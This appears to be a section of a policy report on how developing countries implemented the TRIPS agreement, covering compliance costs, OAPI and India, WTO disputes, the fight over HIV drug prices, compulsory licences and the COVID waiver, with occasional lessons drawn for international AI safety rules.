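TRIPS covers seven kinds of intellectual property, so many governments had to rewrite several statutes at once. They also needed a registration office, and judges and customs officers trained to apply the new laws. *Capacity Building for Management of Intellectual Property Rights* (Leesti and Pengelly, 2002) estimated that even a country with very few applications would need 10 to 15 professionals and about as many support staff. Tanzania had 20 posts in all and Jamaica 51. India had more than 800, while Eritrea, which had not joined the WTO, had one untrained person in its trade ministry.

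Examining patents was the hardest part. An application can run to thousands of pages, and an examiner must compare it with earlier inventions worldwide. The European Patent Office employed more than 5,000 examiners. TRIPS does not require every country to match that, so many poorer countries registered patents without examining them in depth or relied on searches by foreign or regional offices. Jamaica had no trained, practising patent agents. Countries found enforcement harder to delegate. Thailand set up a specialised court for intellectual property, yet the International Chamber of Commerce described the country as Asia's largest source of pirated compact discs.

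The best-known estimate of the cost of compliance comes from a World Bank working paper, *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments* (Finger and Schuler, 1999). As a first approximation, the paper uses what countries had spent in World Bank projects on customs reform, intellectual property, and food and plant safety. These were the subjects of three of the six Uruguay Round agreements that required changes to domestic regulation.

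Finger (2000), in *The WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries*, reports that Mexico spent more than $30 million on intellectual property laws and enforcement. Argentina spent more than $80 million to get its meat, fruit and vegetables accepted in rich countries. Customs reform had about 16 elements, each of which could cost more than $2.5 million, or $40 million together. Finger's total for all three is $150 million, which was more than a year's development budget in eight of the twelve least-developed countries for which he and Schuler could find a figure.

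The total is rough because it draws on middle-income countries and none of the food safety projects had WTO compliance as a stated aim. Finger warns that poorer countries might have to spend more because they start further behind, but they could also choose a simpler system than Mexico's. Leesti and Pengelly collected much lower estimates for intellectual property alone. Bangladesh expected to spend $250,000 on drafting laws and $1.1 million a year on courts, equipment and enforcement. Egypt's estimate was $800,000 at the start and about $1 million a year for training. In 2001 the World Bank estimated that a thorough upgrade would cost $1.5 million to $2 million per country, at most a fifteenth of what Mexico had spent.

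The lower estimates are probably closer to the cost of meeting TRIPS's strict requirements, and the higher ones to the cost of a system that works well. India committed about $19 million over five years to modernising its patent office alone. None of these figures includes the higher prices and royalties that consumers and firms pay to foreign owners. Economists have tried to estimate those too, but Lybbert (2002) argues that one method overstates them, partly because it assumes that no country would have strengthened its laws without TRIPS.

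Patent offices can charge their users. In 1995 Chile collected $6 million in fees for patents, trademarks and similar rights and spent $1 million on running the system. But Bangladesh received only 216 patent applications in 1998, too few to raise much money. Donors mainly finance one-time investments rather than salaries. An AI safety office in a country without a frontier developer would have even more trouble raising money, because it would have almost nobody to charge. It would also have to compete with AI companies for people who can test models.

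Finger's deeper objection was that poorer countries had better uses for the money. Tariff cuts cost a government little to carry out, but regulatory duties have to be funded from the same budget as schools and clinics. He thought the WTO's customs rules would put computers into border posts that had no electricity. He also dated the introduction of medicine patents to 1960 in France, 1977 in Switzerland and 1978 in Italy, which supports what Brazilian officials had argued in the 1980s.

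### Why countries with the same duties acted differently

Carolyn Deere, an Oxford researcher, studied 107 developing countries for her book *The Implementation Game*. *Disparities Seen In Developing Countries' TRIPS Implementation* (Saez, 2007) reports the findings she presented shortly before the book was published. Deere sorted the countries into those that went beyond what TRIPS required, those that made mixed use of its exceptions, and those still working on their laws. A country's income did not predict which group it fell into. The group that went beyond TRIPS included Mexico and Peru, but also 14 least-developed countries, among them Mali, Niger and Cambodia. Brazil had kept many of its options under TRIPS after years of American pressure.

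Deere's explanation combines foreign pressure with domestic politics. Governments and companies that wanted strict laws could use trade deals, threats of disputes and diplomatic demands. They also paid for training, research and publicity. Campaigners for looser laws had no means of coercion and relied on research and advocacy. Which side prevailed in a country depended on who handled intellectual property there. Where few officials understood patents and few local groups cared, the government usually deferred to its intellectual property office, which often took its lead from foreign donors.

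French-speaking Africa is the clearest example of poorer countries adopting stricter rules than TRIPS required, and adopting them sooner. Most of its states belong to the Organisation africaine de la propriété intellectuelle (OAPI), a regional office in Cameroon. A patent from OAPI takes effect in every member state, and its treaty, the Bangui Agreement, serves as their shared intellectual property law. In 1999 the 16 members revised the treaty to comply with TRIPS. *La mise en application de l'Accord sur les ADPIC en Afrique francophone* (Deere, 2009) reports that they gave up many of the options TRIPS left open and in places exceeded its minimums. For example, the revised treaty protected copyright for the author's life plus 70 years, while TRIPS required life plus 50. The revision took effect in 2002, so the twelve least-developed members had TRIPS-level laws more than ten years before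 their extended deadline.

OAPI's management said its members had weighed their own needs. Campaign groups blamed WIPO, France and the drug companies. Some scholars thought the governments had neither the means nor the intention to keep their promise, and pointed out that several went on importing medicines in breach of the new treaty. Deere finds some truth in each account but considers none sufficient. National offices were small and isolated, and other ministries paid little attention to them. OAPI's headquarters had its own income and far more expertise than the governments it served, so members were poorly placed to supervise it. Donors promised money and training, and finance ministries were confident that, with user fees, the new laws would cost them nothing. An Algerian diplomat whom Saez quotes likewise complained that regional offices' decisions bound countries that had never debated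 them.

India took nearly the opposite course. Its 1970 patent law had barred product patents on medicines, and a large industry had grown up copying foreign drugs. India used the full ten years allowed, amending the law in 1999, 2002 and 2005. The 2005 amendment introduced product patents on medicines but excluded new forms of known substances that were no more effective. It let anyone oppose an application before a patent was granted, and it allowed manufacturers already selling certain copied drugs to continue if they paid a royalty. Leesti and Pengelly describe broad consultation in India, including public workshops on disputed topics, and campaign groups with their own patent researchers. In one sub-Saharan country, by contrast, a new copyright law reportedly passed after mainly technical drafting and very little debate.

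India's expertise and its drug industry both pushed it towards using the exceptions, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The French-speaking African states had neither, but they imported nearly all their technology and medicines, so they had at least as much reason as India to delay. Ignorance and dependence on donors are therefore more convincing explanations for their haste than a considered view of their own interests.

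### What technical assistance taught

TRIPS obliges rich countries to provide technical assistance on mutually agreed terms. *Technical assistance as a tool for implementing and expanding intellectual property treaty* describes this assistance as a powerful, though informal, means of putting the treaties into effect. WIPO alone helped at least 134 developing countries between 1996 and 2000, according to Leesti and Pengelly. Without this help, many governments would have been even later in meeting their deadlines.

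Much of the help also steered poorer countries towards strict laws. Deere writes that the French patent office, WIPO, the WTO and UPOV, an organisation that promotes rights over new plant varieties, used training to get the OAPI states to adopt the rules quickly and strictly. The Algerian diplomat said in 2007 that WIPO had mentioned the exceptions in its assistance for only about two years, by which time most developing countries had already passed their laws. Christoph Spennemann, a UN trade lawyer who spoke at the same event, said that countries active in the original negotiations knew the exceptions and used them, while those that had played little part ended up with higher protection.

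These witnesses wanted looser laws, and nobody has compared similar countries that did and did not receive the training. The results of assistance also varied. Kenya's 2001 patent law, for example, included provisions designed to let in generic HIV drugs. Still, the timing supports the critics. So do the African laws, because neutral advice is unlikely to have led twelve of the world's poorest countries to give up a decade of exemption. Proposals for an international body to monitor AI for governments that lack the staff carry the same risk, because whoever supplies the expertise would strongly influence how the rules are interpreted.

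### What two WTO disputes could change

Poor countries rarely faced a formal complaint. The Commission on Intellectual Property Rights counted 24 TRIPS disputes by 2002. Sixteen were between rich countries, and rich countries brought only seven against developing ones.

The United States filed one of the seven cases, DS50, against India in 1996. India did not have to grant patents on medicines until 2005, but TRIPS required it to accept applications from 1995 and hold them in a "mailbox". Without a mailbox, an invention published in 1995 would no longer have counted as new when its inventor applied for an Indian patent ten years later. The government created the mailbox by emergency decree at the end of 1994. The decree lapsed within three months, and so did a bill to replace it when Parliament dissolved in 1996. India told its patent offices to keep accepting applications anyway, although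 the 1970 law still required them to reject claims to medicines themselves.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in December 1997 that these instructions were too weak a legal basis, because a court could have overturned them. In March 1999, about two years and eight months after the complaint, India amended its law with effect back to 1995, a change that Parliament had failed to pass before the ruling. The ruling did not make drug patents available any earlier or prevent any of the exceptions that India wrote into its 2005 law.

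In 2007 the United States challenged China's enforcement in a WTO case, DS362, because China prosecuted piracy and counterfeiting only above certain thresholds, such as 500 illegal copies or 50,000 yuan in sales. TRIPS requires criminal penalties for piracy and counterfeiting on a "commercial scale". In 2009 the panel decided that this scale depends on what is usual for a given product in a given market. It found that the United States had not supplied enough evidence about those markets, so the thresholds stayed in place.

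The United States did win two other points. Chinese law denied copyright to works banned by censors, and customs officers could auction seized counterfeits after merely removing the trademark. China changed both rules in 2010. Banned works gained copyright but stayed banned. The auction ruling covered only imports, while nearly all the counterfeits that Chinese customs seized were exports. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that 82 percent of the software installed in China in 2007 was unlicensed, and 77 percent in 2011.

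Dispute settlement could therefore correct a defective law, but the panel in the Chinese case could not establish from the evidence it had that enforcement was too weak. Evidence of lax AI regulation would be even harder to collect than evidence of piracy, because pirated discs are sold openly in the street.

### Results on the ground

Abbott judges that WTO members implemented TRIPS "well enough", though not always as the rich countries wanted. That seems fair as a judgment of their legislation. Members notified the WTO of 116 laws and regulations under TRIPS in 2024, and such notices increasingly concern amendments to laws already reported.

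The benefits are much less visible in the OAPI countries. OAPI's managers had predicted that the revised treaty would attract investment and technology, but Deere found no significant change in foreign investment between 2002 and 2007, apart from oil. Only 42 of the 374 patents OAPI granted in 2005 went to applicants from its member states. Enforcement was weakest in the areas where these countries might have gained from stronger rights. Five years is a short period, and patent law was never likely to lead to much invention in a region with so little industry, but its governments had adopted the rules early partly because of such promises.

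OAPI's members have since reversed part of that choice by amending the treaty in December 2015. According to Managing IP's *Guide to the new patent and utility model system for OAPI members*, the least-developed members do not have to apply the treaty's rules on medicine patents until 2033. *Implementing the Doha Declaration in OAPI Legislation* (2024) counts twelve such countries among the current 17 members.

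### Complaints without a violation

In the Indian case, the Appellate Body also rejected the panel's reliance on the "legitimate expectations" of patent owners. It held that such expectations belong in non-violation complaints, in which a government argues that another has deprived it of an expected benefit without breaking any rule. TRIPS barred these complaints for its first five years, and WTO members then repeatedly extended the ban, usually by agreement among ministers.

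The TRIPS moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé closed without renewing it. Kilic (2026), in *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose*, explains that governments had long agreed to it in exchange for a second moratorium, on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which the United States wanted to make permanent. Brazil and Turkey blocked that, and both moratoriums expired. Delegates took a draft renewal of the TRIPS moratorium back to Geneva for further talks.

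Lawyers disagree about whether governments can now file non-violation complaints. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, argues that they can, though he thinks such complaints would be very difficult to win. South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, replies in *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) that governments cannot file them until ministers agree by consensus on their scope. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) doubts that many cases will follow.

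Kilic warns that a complaint could target the copyright exceptions that AI companies rely on for training data. Gervais thinks a complaint is more likely to target the enforcement duties in TRIPS, which would give governments another way to challenge laws that look adequate on paper but achieve little. He expects the lapse to matter most in bilateral trade talks, where a stronger country can threaten a complaint without having to prove it.

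## The conflict over access to medicines

In 1996 doctors learned that a combination of drugs could turn HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that the patent owners charged $10,000 to $15,000 a year per patient, and that by 2000 only about one in a thousand infected Africans was receiving treatment. TRIPS limited what governments could do about these prices, and that started the largest public fight over the agreement. TRIPS had not created the prices, since several of the affected countries already granted drug patents.

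### South Africa's medicines law

President Nelson Mandela signed amendments to South Africa's Medicines Act in 1997. Section 15C let the government buy a brand-name drug in whichever country sold it most cheaply, a practice known as parallel importing. In early 1998, about 40 drug companies and their trade association sued, arguing that the law breached the constitution and TRIPS.

The US government backed the companies. In 1998 it put South Africa on the Special 301 watch list and withheld tariff preferences on a few South African products. Vice President Al Gore had raised the law with South African officials, and in June 1999 AIDS activists disrupted the launch of his presidential campaign in protest. That September the United States dropped its objection in return for South Africa's promise to respect TRIPS. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered officials not to press sub-Saharan African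 governments to change HIV drug policies that complied with TRIPS.

The companies went on with the case. In early 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, submitted a brief that shifted the hearing's focus from patent law to AIDS. On 19 April the remaining 38 companies and their association withdrew, according to a government statement, GCIS's *Drug Companies Withdraw Case Against SA Government* (2001). They conceded that the law complied with trade agreements (Swarns, *Drug Makers Drop South Africa Suit Over AIDS Medicine*, 2001) and paid the government's costs. In return, South Africa again promised to obey WTO rules, as it had offered to do for years, according to California Healthline's *Drug Companies Withdraw Lawsuit Against South Africa*.

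The suit still did South Africa considerable harm. During the three years of litigation, the industry closed factories there and cancelled investments. *Taking on Goliath*, a history of the case by the South African legal group SECTION27, puts the delay before the law took effect at seven years. No court ruled on whether TRIPS allowed Section 15C, so other governments had no precedent to rely on.

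### The American complaint against Brazil

Brazil was the first developing country to offer HIV treatment widely. Several early drugs had no patent there, and local factories made cheap copies. But Brazil had begun granting drug patents in 1996, nine years before TRIPS required it to, and newer drugs were expensive. 't Hoen and colleagues report that three patented medicines out of 17 at one point took up 75 percent of the programme's drug budget.

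In a case known as DS199, the United States complained to the WTO about one clause of Brazil's patent law. The clause let the government license a competitor if a patent owner had not manufactured its product in Brazil within three years of receiving the patent. The United States argued that this discriminated between imported and locally made products, which TRIPS forbids. The WTO's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2001) show the American request for a panel on the agenda of 19 January 2001. The members established the panel on 1 February, according to *Brazil's Statutory Compulsory License For Lack of Local Manufacturing* (Levy and Licks, 2017).

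Levy and Licks, both Brazilian lawyers, complain that the press misunderstood the case. The US government made a similar point in a release reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S., Brazil Send HIV/AIDS Dispute to Consultative Mechanism* (2001). They were legally correct that the United States was not challenging a separate article of Brazil's law, which allowed licences in a public health crisis. But Brazil was using the possibility of compulsory licences to bargain with drug companies, and a defeat at the WTO would have removed one ground for issuing them.

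Brazil responded by requesting talks about an American law that required some inventions made by universities with public grants to be manufactured in the United States. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities*, Celso Amorim, then Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, calls this a "small manoeuvre" and says he does not know how much it mattered. On 25 June 2001, two months after the companies backed down in Pretoria, the United States withdrew its case from the WTO. Brazil kept the clause and promised only to give notice before using it. Robert Zoellick, the US Trade Representative, said that litigation had not been constructive, especially since Brazil had never used the clause. The United States reserved the right to bring the case again.

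### The fall in the price of treatment

Under pressure from campaigners, five drug companies began offering discounts to poor countries in May 2000. In early 2001, Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered a three-drug combination to every country for less than a dollar a day. The prices below come from 't Hoen and colleagues.

| Date | Offer | Price per patient per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Patent owners' usual price | $10,000 to $15,000 |
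| Early 2001 | Lowest price a patent owner had announced for Cipla's combination | About $1,000 |
| Early 2001 | Cipla | $350 |
| About 2010 | Cheapest generic first-line treatment | $67 |

A health ministry with $1 million for drugs could treat 100 people at $10,000 each, about 2,900 at Cipla's price, and about 14,900 at $67. Cipla could make the drugs because India did not yet grant product patents on medicines. For the same reason, Indian firms could combine three drugs in one pill, while in rich countries the three companies that held the patents would have had to agree on terms.

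The price fell much more in some countries than in others. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* compares the yearly cost of one drug combination in five Latin American and Caribbean countries. Between May 2001 and May 2002, the cost fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $3,914 to $3,820 in Mexico. Patents may explain part of the gap, because they kept Indian generics out of some markets. The companies also reserved their discounts for the poorest countries, which would have excluded Mexico in any case.

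Donors later bought most of the drugs. The US government's AIDS programme raised the generic share of its HIV drug purchases from 15 percent in 2005 to 89 percent in 2008, which saved an estimated $323 million. By 2010 more than five million people in developing countries were on treatment. Competition among generic manufacturers was probably the main reason prices fell, since the patent owners' best public offer was still almost three times Cipla's. Donors' money then gave the manufacturers a market large enough to bring costs down further.

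Prices for the standard first-line treatment have not risen again, although 't Hoen and colleagues feared in 2011 that drug prices would rise because India had begun to patent newer drugs. The Medicines Patent Pool, which 't Hoen then directed, negotiates licences that let generic firms copy patented drugs for poorer countries. In 2014 it obtained a licence for dolutegravir, now the core of that treatment, and by 2018 a combination containing it cost about $75 a year.

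### The Doha Declaration

By late 2001, African governments, Brazil and India wanted the WTO to confirm that TRIPS left them free to deal with health crises. That autumn someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and officials in the United States and Canada talked of overriding Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. This made it awkward for either government to tell poorer countries to respect patents during an epidemic that was killing millions.

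Trade ministers from the WTO's 142 members met in Doha in November and agreed on a declaration after an all-night session. Lewis, who covered the meeting for the science news site SciDev.Net, reported that failure to agree would have endangered the whole meeting. Rich countries wanted the meeting to launch a new round of trade talks, so developing countries could use linkage themselves by making their consent to the round depend on a text about medicines.

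The declaration, as quoted in MSF Access Campaign's *2001*, states that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures" to protect public health. It confirms that each government may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences, decide what counts as a national emergency, and set its own rule on parallel imports, the issue in the South African case. The least-developed countries also won the first extension of their deadline for medicine patents.

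None of this changed the text of TRIPS, and its defenders could fairly say that the agreement had always allowed compulsory licences. But the declaration made them less risky to use, because a government threatened by another country could now cite a unanimous statement by the members. In 2018 a WTO panel ruling on Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes treated part of the declaration as an agreement among members on how to interpret TRIPS.

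Governments used this freedom. More than 60 developing countries bought generic versions of patented medicines on a large scale after Doha, according to 't Hoen and colleagues. Seventeen low- and middle-income countries issued compulsory licences or similar government orders for HIV drugs. Twenty-six of the 32 least-developed countries in the WTO authorised imports under the declaration's special terms.

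### How a compulsory licence works

Article 31 of TRIPS sets out the procedure.

1. A manufacturer or government agency asks the patent owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms. It can skip this step in an emergency, for public non-commercial use, or where the government is correcting anti-competitive conduct.
2. If the owner refuses or the talks drag on, the applicant turns to the national authority, usually the patent office or a ministry. The authority decides the case on its own merits and fixes the scope and length of the licence.
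3. The authority sets an adequate payment for the owner. The owner can ask a court or other independent body to review both the payment and the licence.
4. The licensee obtains the drug regulator's approval and starts making or importing the drug. The patent stays in force, and the owner can go on selling its own version.

Rich countries have used such licences too. Canada issued 613 for medicines between 1969 and 1992 and had some of the lowest drug prices among industrialised countries. It abandoned the system as a condition of joining the North American Free Trade Agreement.

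Article 31 also requires that production under the licence be "predominantly" for the domestic market. Brazil could meet this condition because it had factories. A country without factories could license imports, but it still needed a supplier abroad. If the drug was also patented in the supplier's country, that government could not license a factory to produce mainly for export. The problem grew once India, the main supplier, lost its exemption.

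The ministers at Doha saw the gap and asked for a solution. WTO members agreed on a waiver in August 2003 and later made it a permanent amendment, Article 31bis, which came into force on 23 January 2017. The WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026) describes the steps. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug and the quantity it needs. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also show that it cannot make the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the importing country issues its own compulsory licence. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to produce for that order and notifies the WTO of the terms. Neither country needs the WTO's permission. Before shipping, the manufacturer must post the quantities, the destination and the product's distinguishing features on a website, so that others can spot drugs diverted to richer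 markets. The patent owner receives payment only in the exporting country.

### Canada's shipments to Rwanda

In the system's one well-known use, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, asked the Canadian generic company Apotex to develop a three-in-one HIV pill for export. The dates below come mainly from a 2010 Canadian statement to the WTO, published by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI).

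| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2004 | Canada's parliament passes a law to apply the 2003 waiver; it takes effect a year later |
| December 2005 | Apotex submits the pill to Canada's drug regulator |
| Mid-2006 | The regulator approves it |
| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent owners for voluntary licences |
| 19 July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
| 4 September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence |
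| 19 September 2007 | Canada's patent commissioner grants it |
| October 2007 | Rwanda invites bids for the order |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships 7,628,000 tablets |

The first pills left Canada 14 months after Rwanda's notification and five years after the WTO waiver. At two tablets a day, the two shipments were enough to treat just under 20,000 people for a year. *Delivery past due* (Elliott, 2008) gives the price as $146 per patient per year, compared with $176 for the cheapest generic then on public record.

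The Canadian government told the WTO that its system had worked. It said the legal procedure took just over two months of the three and a half years, and the rest was spent developing the drug, finding a buyer, bidding and manufacturing. The dates support this, but they don't explain why the pill went a year without a buyer after it was approved. MSF looked for a government willing to notify the WTO and eventually dropped its plan to order the drug. Rwanda came forward only after the Clinton Foundation became involved.

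Elliott, who wrote for a Canadian HIV legal group, blames part of the delay on a rule requiring Apotex to name the destination country to the patent owners before applying for a licence. A small country therefore risked retaliation before it knew whether it would get any drugs. That is plausible after what had happened to South Africa, although Rwanda also needed the pill less than the story suggests. An MSF campaigner quoted in Cronin (2007) said Rwanda already imported generic versions. Countries did not need Article 31bis for drugs that Indian firms could supply freely.

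Canada had added obstacles of its own, such as a list of eligible drugs and a two-year limit on each licence. *The politics behind the implementation of the WTO Paragraph 6 Decision* (Esmail and Kohler, 2012) found that patents and trade rules dominated the 2004 parliamentary hearings on the law, while the difficulties that importing countries might face received very little attention. In *Canadian Made Life Saving HIV/AIDS Drug Heading to Africa* (2008), Apotex called the process "too complex" and objected that the company would have to repeat it for every order. A bill to simplify the law passed the House of Commons in March 2011 but stalled in the Senate and died when an election followed.

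South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) calls the system "practically unused" and reports that 25 WTO members had still not accepted the amendment by late 2025. The WTO received no notifications under the system in 2025.

### The COVID-19 waiver

The pandemic tested the exceptions again. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend their TRIPS obligations on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for products needed against COVID-19, including vaccines, tests and treatments. More than 60 governments eventually sponsored the proposal. The EU, Britain and Switzerland opposed it and argued that compulsory licences were enough. In May 2021 the United States announced support for a waiver, but only for vaccines.

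Bolivia's experience tested the European argument. While co-sponsoring the waiver, Bolivia also tried to use Article 31bis, as Knowledge Ecology International's *Bolivia seeks to import COVID-19 vaccines from Biolyse* (2021) reports. It had a contract with Biolyse, a small Canadian drug maker, for 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Johnson & Johnson refused to negotiate a licence. Biolyse could not apply for a compulsory licence until the Canadian government added COVID-19 vaccines to its list of eligible products, according to South Centre's *Canada's Political Choices Restrain Vaccine Equity* (2021). A Bolivian witness told the House of Commons of Canada that the request had needed only political will. Canada never issued the licence. The system failed more clearly in Bolivia's case than in Rwanda's, because Bolivia was willing to import from the start. But a patent licence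 would not have given Biolyse the cell lines and manufacturing know-how, so the doses might not have arrived in time even if Canada had issued one.

The decision ministers reached on 17 June 2022 was much narrower than the original proposal. It covered only vaccines and did not affect copyright, designs or most trade secrets. It let eligible developing countries authorise production without the patent owner's consent and export as much of it as they liked. It also clarified that the protection of clinical trial data need not prevent this. In effect, it offered a simpler form of compulsory licence for five years.

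By then the world had more vaccine than it could use. The WTO received no report of any country using the decision in 2025, and countries have until 17 June 2027 to do so. This is weak evidence about whether patents held back supply in early 2021, when doses were scarce, because no waiver existed then. The negotiations took 20 months, which was too slow for a pandemic.

Ministers had also promised to settle within six months whether to extend the decision to tests and treatments, but they missed the deadline. The United States asked for more time and commissioned a study from its International Trade Commission, which reported in October 2023. In early 2024 members acknowledged that they could not agree, and they did not extend the decision at the ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi. Treatments were arguably a better candidate for a waiver than vaccines, since a competent generic firm can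 usually copy a pill without the inventor's help.

### What the defenders of patents got right

Drug companies argued that without patents there would be no HIV drugs to copy. Patents do pay for a great deal of research, and the companies that developed these drugs profited from sales in rich countries. But very little of that revenue came from the poorest countries. Companies also kept developing HIV drugs after generics dominated the African market, including dolutegravir, which went on sale in 2013.

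Patents in poor countries also did little to produce drugs for diseases found mainly there. According to 't Hoen and colleagues, only 20 of the 1,556 new drugs marketed worldwide between 1975 and 2004 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. In 2006 a World Health Organization (WHO) commission found no evidence that applying TRIPS in developing countries would significantly increase research on such diseases, because the patients could not pay enough to attract it. The companies' argument is stronger for middle-income countries such as Brazil and Thailand, whose health systems could contribute to research costs.

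Other defenders pointed out that most essential medicines had no patent in most poor countries. In *Do Patents for Antiretroviral Drugs Constrain Access to AIDS Treatment in Africa?*, Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White (2001) looked for patents on 15 HIV drugs in 53 African countries and found them in only about a fifth of the possible combinations of drug and country. This was a useful correction to campaigners who blamed patents alone for poor access to medicines.

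It was also incomplete. Few of those countries could make drugs, so their supply depended on patents in the countries that could, above all India. Patents were more common in larger markets such as South Africa, which had more people with HIV than any other country. Counting patents on drugs on the WHO's list of essential medicines was misleading because the WHO left most HIV drugs off the list until 2002, partly because they cost so much.

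The argument about weak health systems has the best support. Esmail and Kohler call poor access to medicines more than a "single failure" and list missing clinics and staff, corruption and bad prescribing alongside price. South Africa is the obvious example. CorpWatch's *South Africa* reports that when the companies withdrew, the government said it had no plans to buy generics, although 4.7 million South Africans had HIV. The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug firms yield to cry of the poor* adds that the country lacked the means to distribute the drugs widely and that its government doubted their safety. Large-scale public treatment began only in 2004. Worldwide, even after the first steep price cuts, only about 300,000 of the six million people who needed treatment were getting it.

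Lower prices were probably necessary, though not enough on their own. Brazil had shown that a developing country could deliver the treatment. At $10,000 a patient, the drugs for five million people would have cost $50 billion a year, far more than donors were likely to pay. At $350 a patient, they would have cost $1.75 billion.

### What the backlash changed

The conflict most clearly changed how governments read TRIPS. Before the Doha Declaration of 2001, a health minister who proposed a compulsory licence could expect a warning that it was illegal, whereas afterwards the argument was usually about whether the licence was wise and how much to pay. Campaigners also secured Article 31bis, the first amendment to any WTO agreement, although it has helped patients far less than the declaration did.

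The United States also changed its conduct, but less completely. In 2001 the Bush administration said it would not object when countries used TRIPS exceptions to deal with major health crises. In 2007 Congress made the administration soften some of the drug patent terms in pending trade agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama. But that same year the US Trade Representative moved Thailand to its priority watch list, citing the country's compulsory licences, one of which covered a heart drug.

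TRIPS stayed in place, and so did most TRIPS-plus terms, some of which can undo what countries won at Doha. Data exclusivity, for example, can keep a generic drug off the market even after a government has licensed a manufacturer to use the patent.

A country can also remove such terms if no trade agreement requires them. Brazil's 1996 law guaranteed every patent at least ten years from the date of grant, however long the examination took, so some lasted more than 30 years in total. TRIPS did not require this guarantee. Brazil's Supreme Court struck it down by nine votes to two on 6 May 2021 (South Centre, 2021).

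Developing countries got the rules reinterpreted, but only seven years after TRIPS was signed, following an epidemic that killed millions and a worldwide campaign. That would be a slow remedy if AI safety rules cut poorer countries off from systems they needed. The campaigners also had an unusually strong case, since anyone could compare prices of $10,000 and $350 and see what the difference meant for a patient.

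## What statistical studies show about trade-linked rules

TRIPS is a single agreement, so its history cannot show how often trade linkage works. Economists and political scientists have sought more general answers by comparing many treaties, or by measuring what happened to medicines when countries changed their patent laws. Some proposals for AI treaties rely on a review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). It found that trade and finance treaties generally worked, that most other treaties did not, and that penalties might make those more effective.

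### The review of treaty effects

Hoffman's team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, as he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus. The team had published its plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. The plan listed comparisons by policy area and by enforcement mechanism, which makes it less likely that the team tried many comparisons and kept the striking ones.

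The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5 points, its Z-statistic is 4. If another finds that a treaty cut torture by 30 percent, with a standard error of 20 points, its Z-statistic is 1.5. The trade result scores higher, although the torture treaty may have done far more good, because a high Z-statistic means that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. Trade researchers also have an advantage because customs offices record trade between most pairs of countries every year, so even small changes can be detected.

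Poirier and Hoffman report in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to an increase in child labour. The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only the treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better.

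The review does not support concluding from these findings that an AI safety treaty with trade penalties would work. Researchers judge trade treaties mainly by whether they increase trade, and the treaties do well by that measure. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, which pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, finds a positive effect on average. But exporters in every member country want more trade, whereas a safety rule requires a government to impose costs on companies it may be proud of. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, also told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, so penalties cannot explain why these treaties did better than the rest.

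The review also linked GATT to a fall in child labour. GATT contained no rule against child labour, so any such effect must have come from trade itself, perhaps through higher family incomes, rather than from a trade-linked rule.

The finding on enforcement is more relevant to AI, but there are reasons to doubt it. With 53 treaties spread over six policy areas, the comparison cannot include many treaties with real penalties, and expelling a country from a treaty body is quite different from putting a tariff on its exports. Studies that measured change from the signing of a treaty also found the largest effects, while those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones and those that measured from entry into force found none. A treaty's penalties apply only once it is in force, so they are unlikely to have caused changes that came earlier. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations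 change what governments regard as normal behaviour. Another possibility is that governments sign treaties when they have already decided to change.

### Why good compliance can mislead

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) examines that possibility. It responds to a group of scholars who had noticed that governments usually obey treaties, even though other governments rarely punish breaches. These scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, thought that most breaches came from vague texts, weak administrations or economic shocks, and they recommended advice, money and openness over sanctions.

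Downs and colleagues accepted that governments mostly comply with treaties but not the conclusion drawn from it, because a high rate of compliance may only mean that the rules were easy. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds no difference. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments choose their treaties in much the same way, and seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break.

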